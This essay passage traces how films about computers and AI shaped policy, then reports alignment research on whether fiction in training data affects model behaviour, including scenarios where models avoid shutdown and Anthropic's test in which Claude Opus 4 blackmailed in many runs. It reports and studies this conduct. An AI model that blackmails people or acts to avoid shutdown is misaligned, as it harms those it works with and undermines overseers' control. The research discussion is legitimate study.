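Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anybody who got into one part of a shared network could move through the rest. Military panels led by Ware and by James Anderson reported in 1970 and 1972, as *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) recounts. The Pentagon's criteria for trustworthy computer systems, cited in a later RAND paper, are dated 15 August 1983. That is only ten weeks after the screening, so work on the criteria probably began before it.

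The directive started as a revision of a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The CIA has released an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite the old policy, and the group first met on 29 August to look at a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The note contains nothing about the film or the president's question.

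One detail does support Kaplan. The CIA official who wrote the note pointed out that the new draft also covered "Automated Information Systems", meaning computers, and that this significantly changed its scope. If the president had just asked about hacked computers, that would be a good reason to add them. But the NSA also stood to gain, since its staff had written the first draft and the final version put its director in charge. That final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives progress in microelectronics and foreign spying as its reasons.

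New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents the film as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. It is certainly the best example involving a dangerous computer. Reagan's question probably made the work more urgent and may have widened it, but a similar directive would very likely have come within a few years anyway.

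Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, denies that films shaped Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed his views on both much earlier. That is plausible, but his argument doesn't cover computer security, on which Reagan had no known earlier views.

Ware had also advised the screenwriters, who doubted that a teenager could dial into a computer at NORAD. He told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. His warning reached a president through the film, 16 years after he made it.

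The film also reached policymakers through Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it while they considered anti-hacking bills. Those bills led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law on hacking. Here legislators used the film openly, but the clips may only have illustrated bills whose sponsors had already made up their minds.

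The directive had less support in Congress. Representative Jack Brooks didn't want the NSA, which isn't allowed to spy on Americans, to oversee civilian computers, and he wrote a law that took that power away from the agency. The president signed a revised directive on 5 July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

All of this concerned people who break into computers, so the best-documented case of a film about dangerous AI changing policy is a case about hacking. The published text of the directive doesn't mention the film's other danger, a machine that takes over the decision to launch. The screenwriters cared about that danger, and so did General James Hartinger, the commander they met at NORAD. Lasker remembers him saying that the Pentagon kept pressing him to get humans out of the loop so that it could move faster. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised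 on the film, credits it with putting more humans back in the loop, but he offers no evidence.

### Biden at Camp David

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required large AI developers to share their safety tests with the government, according to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024). In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) that day, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said the two had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. If Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

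Two days later, another Fortune article said the film had "helped inspire" the order. Reed had not claimed that, and his joke works only because Biden was already worried about AI.

The same Associated Press story, which SHOOTonline also carried, describes months of preparation. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The White House had also published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, nine months before the film opened. The White House also faced a deadline, since world leaders were meeting that week at Britain's AI safety summit, as Tech.co's *White House Gets “Aggressive” on AI With First Executive Order* points out.

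*Mission: Impossible* doesn't seem to have shaped the order's contents, which include biased algorithms, privacy and lost jobs, subjects the film doesn't cover. It may have strengthened Biden's resolve a little, but the only evidence is one remark by an aide. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### *The Terminator* among the diplomats

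Campaigners against autonomous weapons cannot avoid science fiction. Sir Andrew Pulford, then head of the Royal Air Force, said that a "Terminator 2-type world" was "undoubtedly coming", according to *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an essay from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS.

In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter studied how popular culture affects the campaign for a ban. She interviewed the campaign's leading figures in depth and attended its main events. She noted that other scholars had often claimed that popular culture influences world politics, but few had tested this by observation.

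Science fiction could help or hinder such a campaign. A lawyer for a campaign group and an officer who wants the weapons may share no technical vocabulary, but both have seen *The Terminator*, so either can use it to start a conversation. ICDS recommends science fiction to experts and officials for the same reason. But a diplomat who wants to avoid the subject can laugh it off. One reader of Carpenter's post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva feared that the phrase "killer robots", which brings the film to mind, lets interested parties belittle a serious issue.

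Carpenter replied that her survey had found little effect on the public either way. From her conversations with campaigners, she thought they had chosen the phrase mainly to interest the media, and that it had worked. A label can therefore help a campaign by attracting journalists, even if it doesn't persuade the public.

David Kirby told MEL Magazine that scientists who advised on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) wanted to reduce what they called the "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh off the danger. He thinks people took asteroids more seriously afterwards. The films may have helped because they gave a fair picture of real asteroids. A campaigner who brings up *The Terminator* has to explain which parts of the film to ignore.

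Carpenter could watch campaigners use films, so her method suits the question of how they do it, but it can't show whether any government changed its position. Paul Scharre has wondered in print whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron hadn't made his films. That can't be tested directly, though few of the opponents in Young and Carpenter's experiment mentioned science fiction.

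### An article that needed a film

In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article about superintelligence in the *Huffington Post*. They timed it to the release of *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a dying AI researcher whose mind lives on in a computer. They wrote that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake humanity ever made. They argued that people would prepare if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, yet very few were preparing for AI.

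*Transcendence* gave the four professors an occasion to publish their worries about the distant future. An editor who would otherwise have no room for such an article may find some in the week when a film starring Depp as a professor comes out. *The Independent* ran a version in May with the film's title in its headline. The four were already convinced, and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute the month before the film's release. The film did poorly with critics and audiences, but that hardly affected its usefulness as an occasion for the article.

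### OpenAI and *Her*

Films sometimes influence AI companies through the fictional products they show. In *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his operating system. Sam Altman praised the film in 2023 as prophetic about how people would use AI. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that chatted, laughed and flirted, and Altman posted the single word "her".

A week later Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the system in the film, said in a statement that Altman had asked her the previous September to be the voice of ChatGPT and she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI went ahead with it before they had spoken. She was shocked at how much one of the voices, called Sky, resembled her own. OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied any imitation, saying the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before anyone approached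 Johansson. Users had been able to choose Sky since September 2023.

OpenAI may well be right about the casting, but Altman's two requests and his post show that he wanted people to think of *Her*. That doesn't mean OpenAI built a talking assistant because of the film. Apple had released Siri in 2011, two years before *Her*, and speech is an obvious next step for a chatbot. The film's influence is clearest in the marketing, and perhaps in the assistant's flirtatious manner.

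Kirby's argument about invented technology fits this case closely. *Her* shows a product that works very well but leaves a man heartbroken, and OpenAI used the film's title to advertise its own product.

### An experiment written for officials

AI companies also produce their own stories. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail test was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The test therefore had much the same purpose as *Slaughterbots*, which campaigners showed to diplomats in Geneva, except that nobody scripted the model's choice to blackmail.

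The set-up still reads like a thriller, and Anthropic now thinks that the model read it that way too.

### Stories that machines read

A language model such as Claude first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it from the internet. That text includes film plots, reviews and arguments about Skynet. The developer later trains the model to behave as a helpful assistant. If the AIs in the text usually turn on their makers, a model that has to predict what "an AI" does next may predict betrayal and then act it out. Fiction could affect AI in this way even if nobody took it seriously.

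Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small models from scratch. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, the team removed text about AI in general and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL, which affected about 9% of the material. Two others were trained on ordinary web text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

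The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action was always tempting, for example because it avoided a shutdown. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios, and the team held back the rest to see whether any effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

| What the model had read | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
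|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects the choices a model makes. Good examples lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 points, while bad examples raised it by only 6 and had no effect on scenarios they didn't cover.

In the next stage, Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs then made the bad choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. The model given extra bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when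 a model has already learned it well. The harm persisted after this stage only when they added the bad examples late.

None of this evidence separates the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI. The filter removed research papers and news as well as text about HAL, and the artificial documents ranged from lecture transcripts to film plots. Claude wrote the test scenarios from texts on AI safety, including the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor. If gloomy text makes models worse, researchers' warnings may be as much to blame as films like *The Terminator*.

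Tice and colleagues tested friendly fiction separately, using 5,219 old stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful artificial companion. The stories worked far less well than the targeted documents, perhaps because most of a story is plot and scenery, or because the targeted documents resembled the test. The researchers did not train any model on hostile fiction alone. Their models were also very small by current standards, and they lacked the resources to train each version more than once.

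### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post Anthropic published in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail or had failed to prevent it. They settled on the second explanation. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it gave little guidance for situations in which the model acts by itself. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs, "most likely" from science fiction.

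The evidence is indirect. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it had left its trained character. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs improved its behaviour, although none of the stories was about blackmail. In one experiment, such stories together with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's version for general readers, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, and no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

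The claim was stated with more certainty as it spread. On X, Anthropic wrote that it believed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" was to blame. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, left out that qualification. The story about Biden and *Mission: Impossible* had also become stronger as it was repeated.

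The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that there is no proof that stories about AI taught Claude to blackmail. "Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The author accepts that models learn behaviour from their training data, but suggests that Claude may have learned this from the many stories in which a desperate human employee blackmails somebody. The scenario also strongly suggests blackmail, because the emails reveal an affair that Claude could use. And training on many good examples could suppress the behaviour whatever its source. One reader replied that the stories still show how much a model's early training data matters, even after later training, and that the best fix for a problem needn't reveal its cause.

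Both are right, but the reader's point isn't enough to support the claim about science fiction. Anthropic's most efficient remedy was a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas, but its success doesn't show that bad advice caused the blackmail. A better test would be to train one model without stories about hostile machines and another without stories about human blackmailers, then run the blackmail test on both.

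The essay also argues that the theory is convenient for an AI company because it puts pressure on critics to keep quiet. Anthropic didn't ask anybody to stop writing, but many people on X took the message that way. A company chooses its models' training data and can filter it or add to it, whereas the writers of *2001* had no idea that a machine would one day be trained on stories about HAL. Filtering has limits, though, because a very capable system could arrive at instrumental goals without Skynet stories in its training data, and it could learn about power from any history of the Spanish conquests.

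A separate problem is how long the effects of reading last. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models read about 190 million tokens on a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then trained them on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in conversation.

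If real systems work like this, a modest amount of later training can undo what a model absorbed from decades of films about killer machines, and just as easily undo what it absorbed from stories about kind ones.
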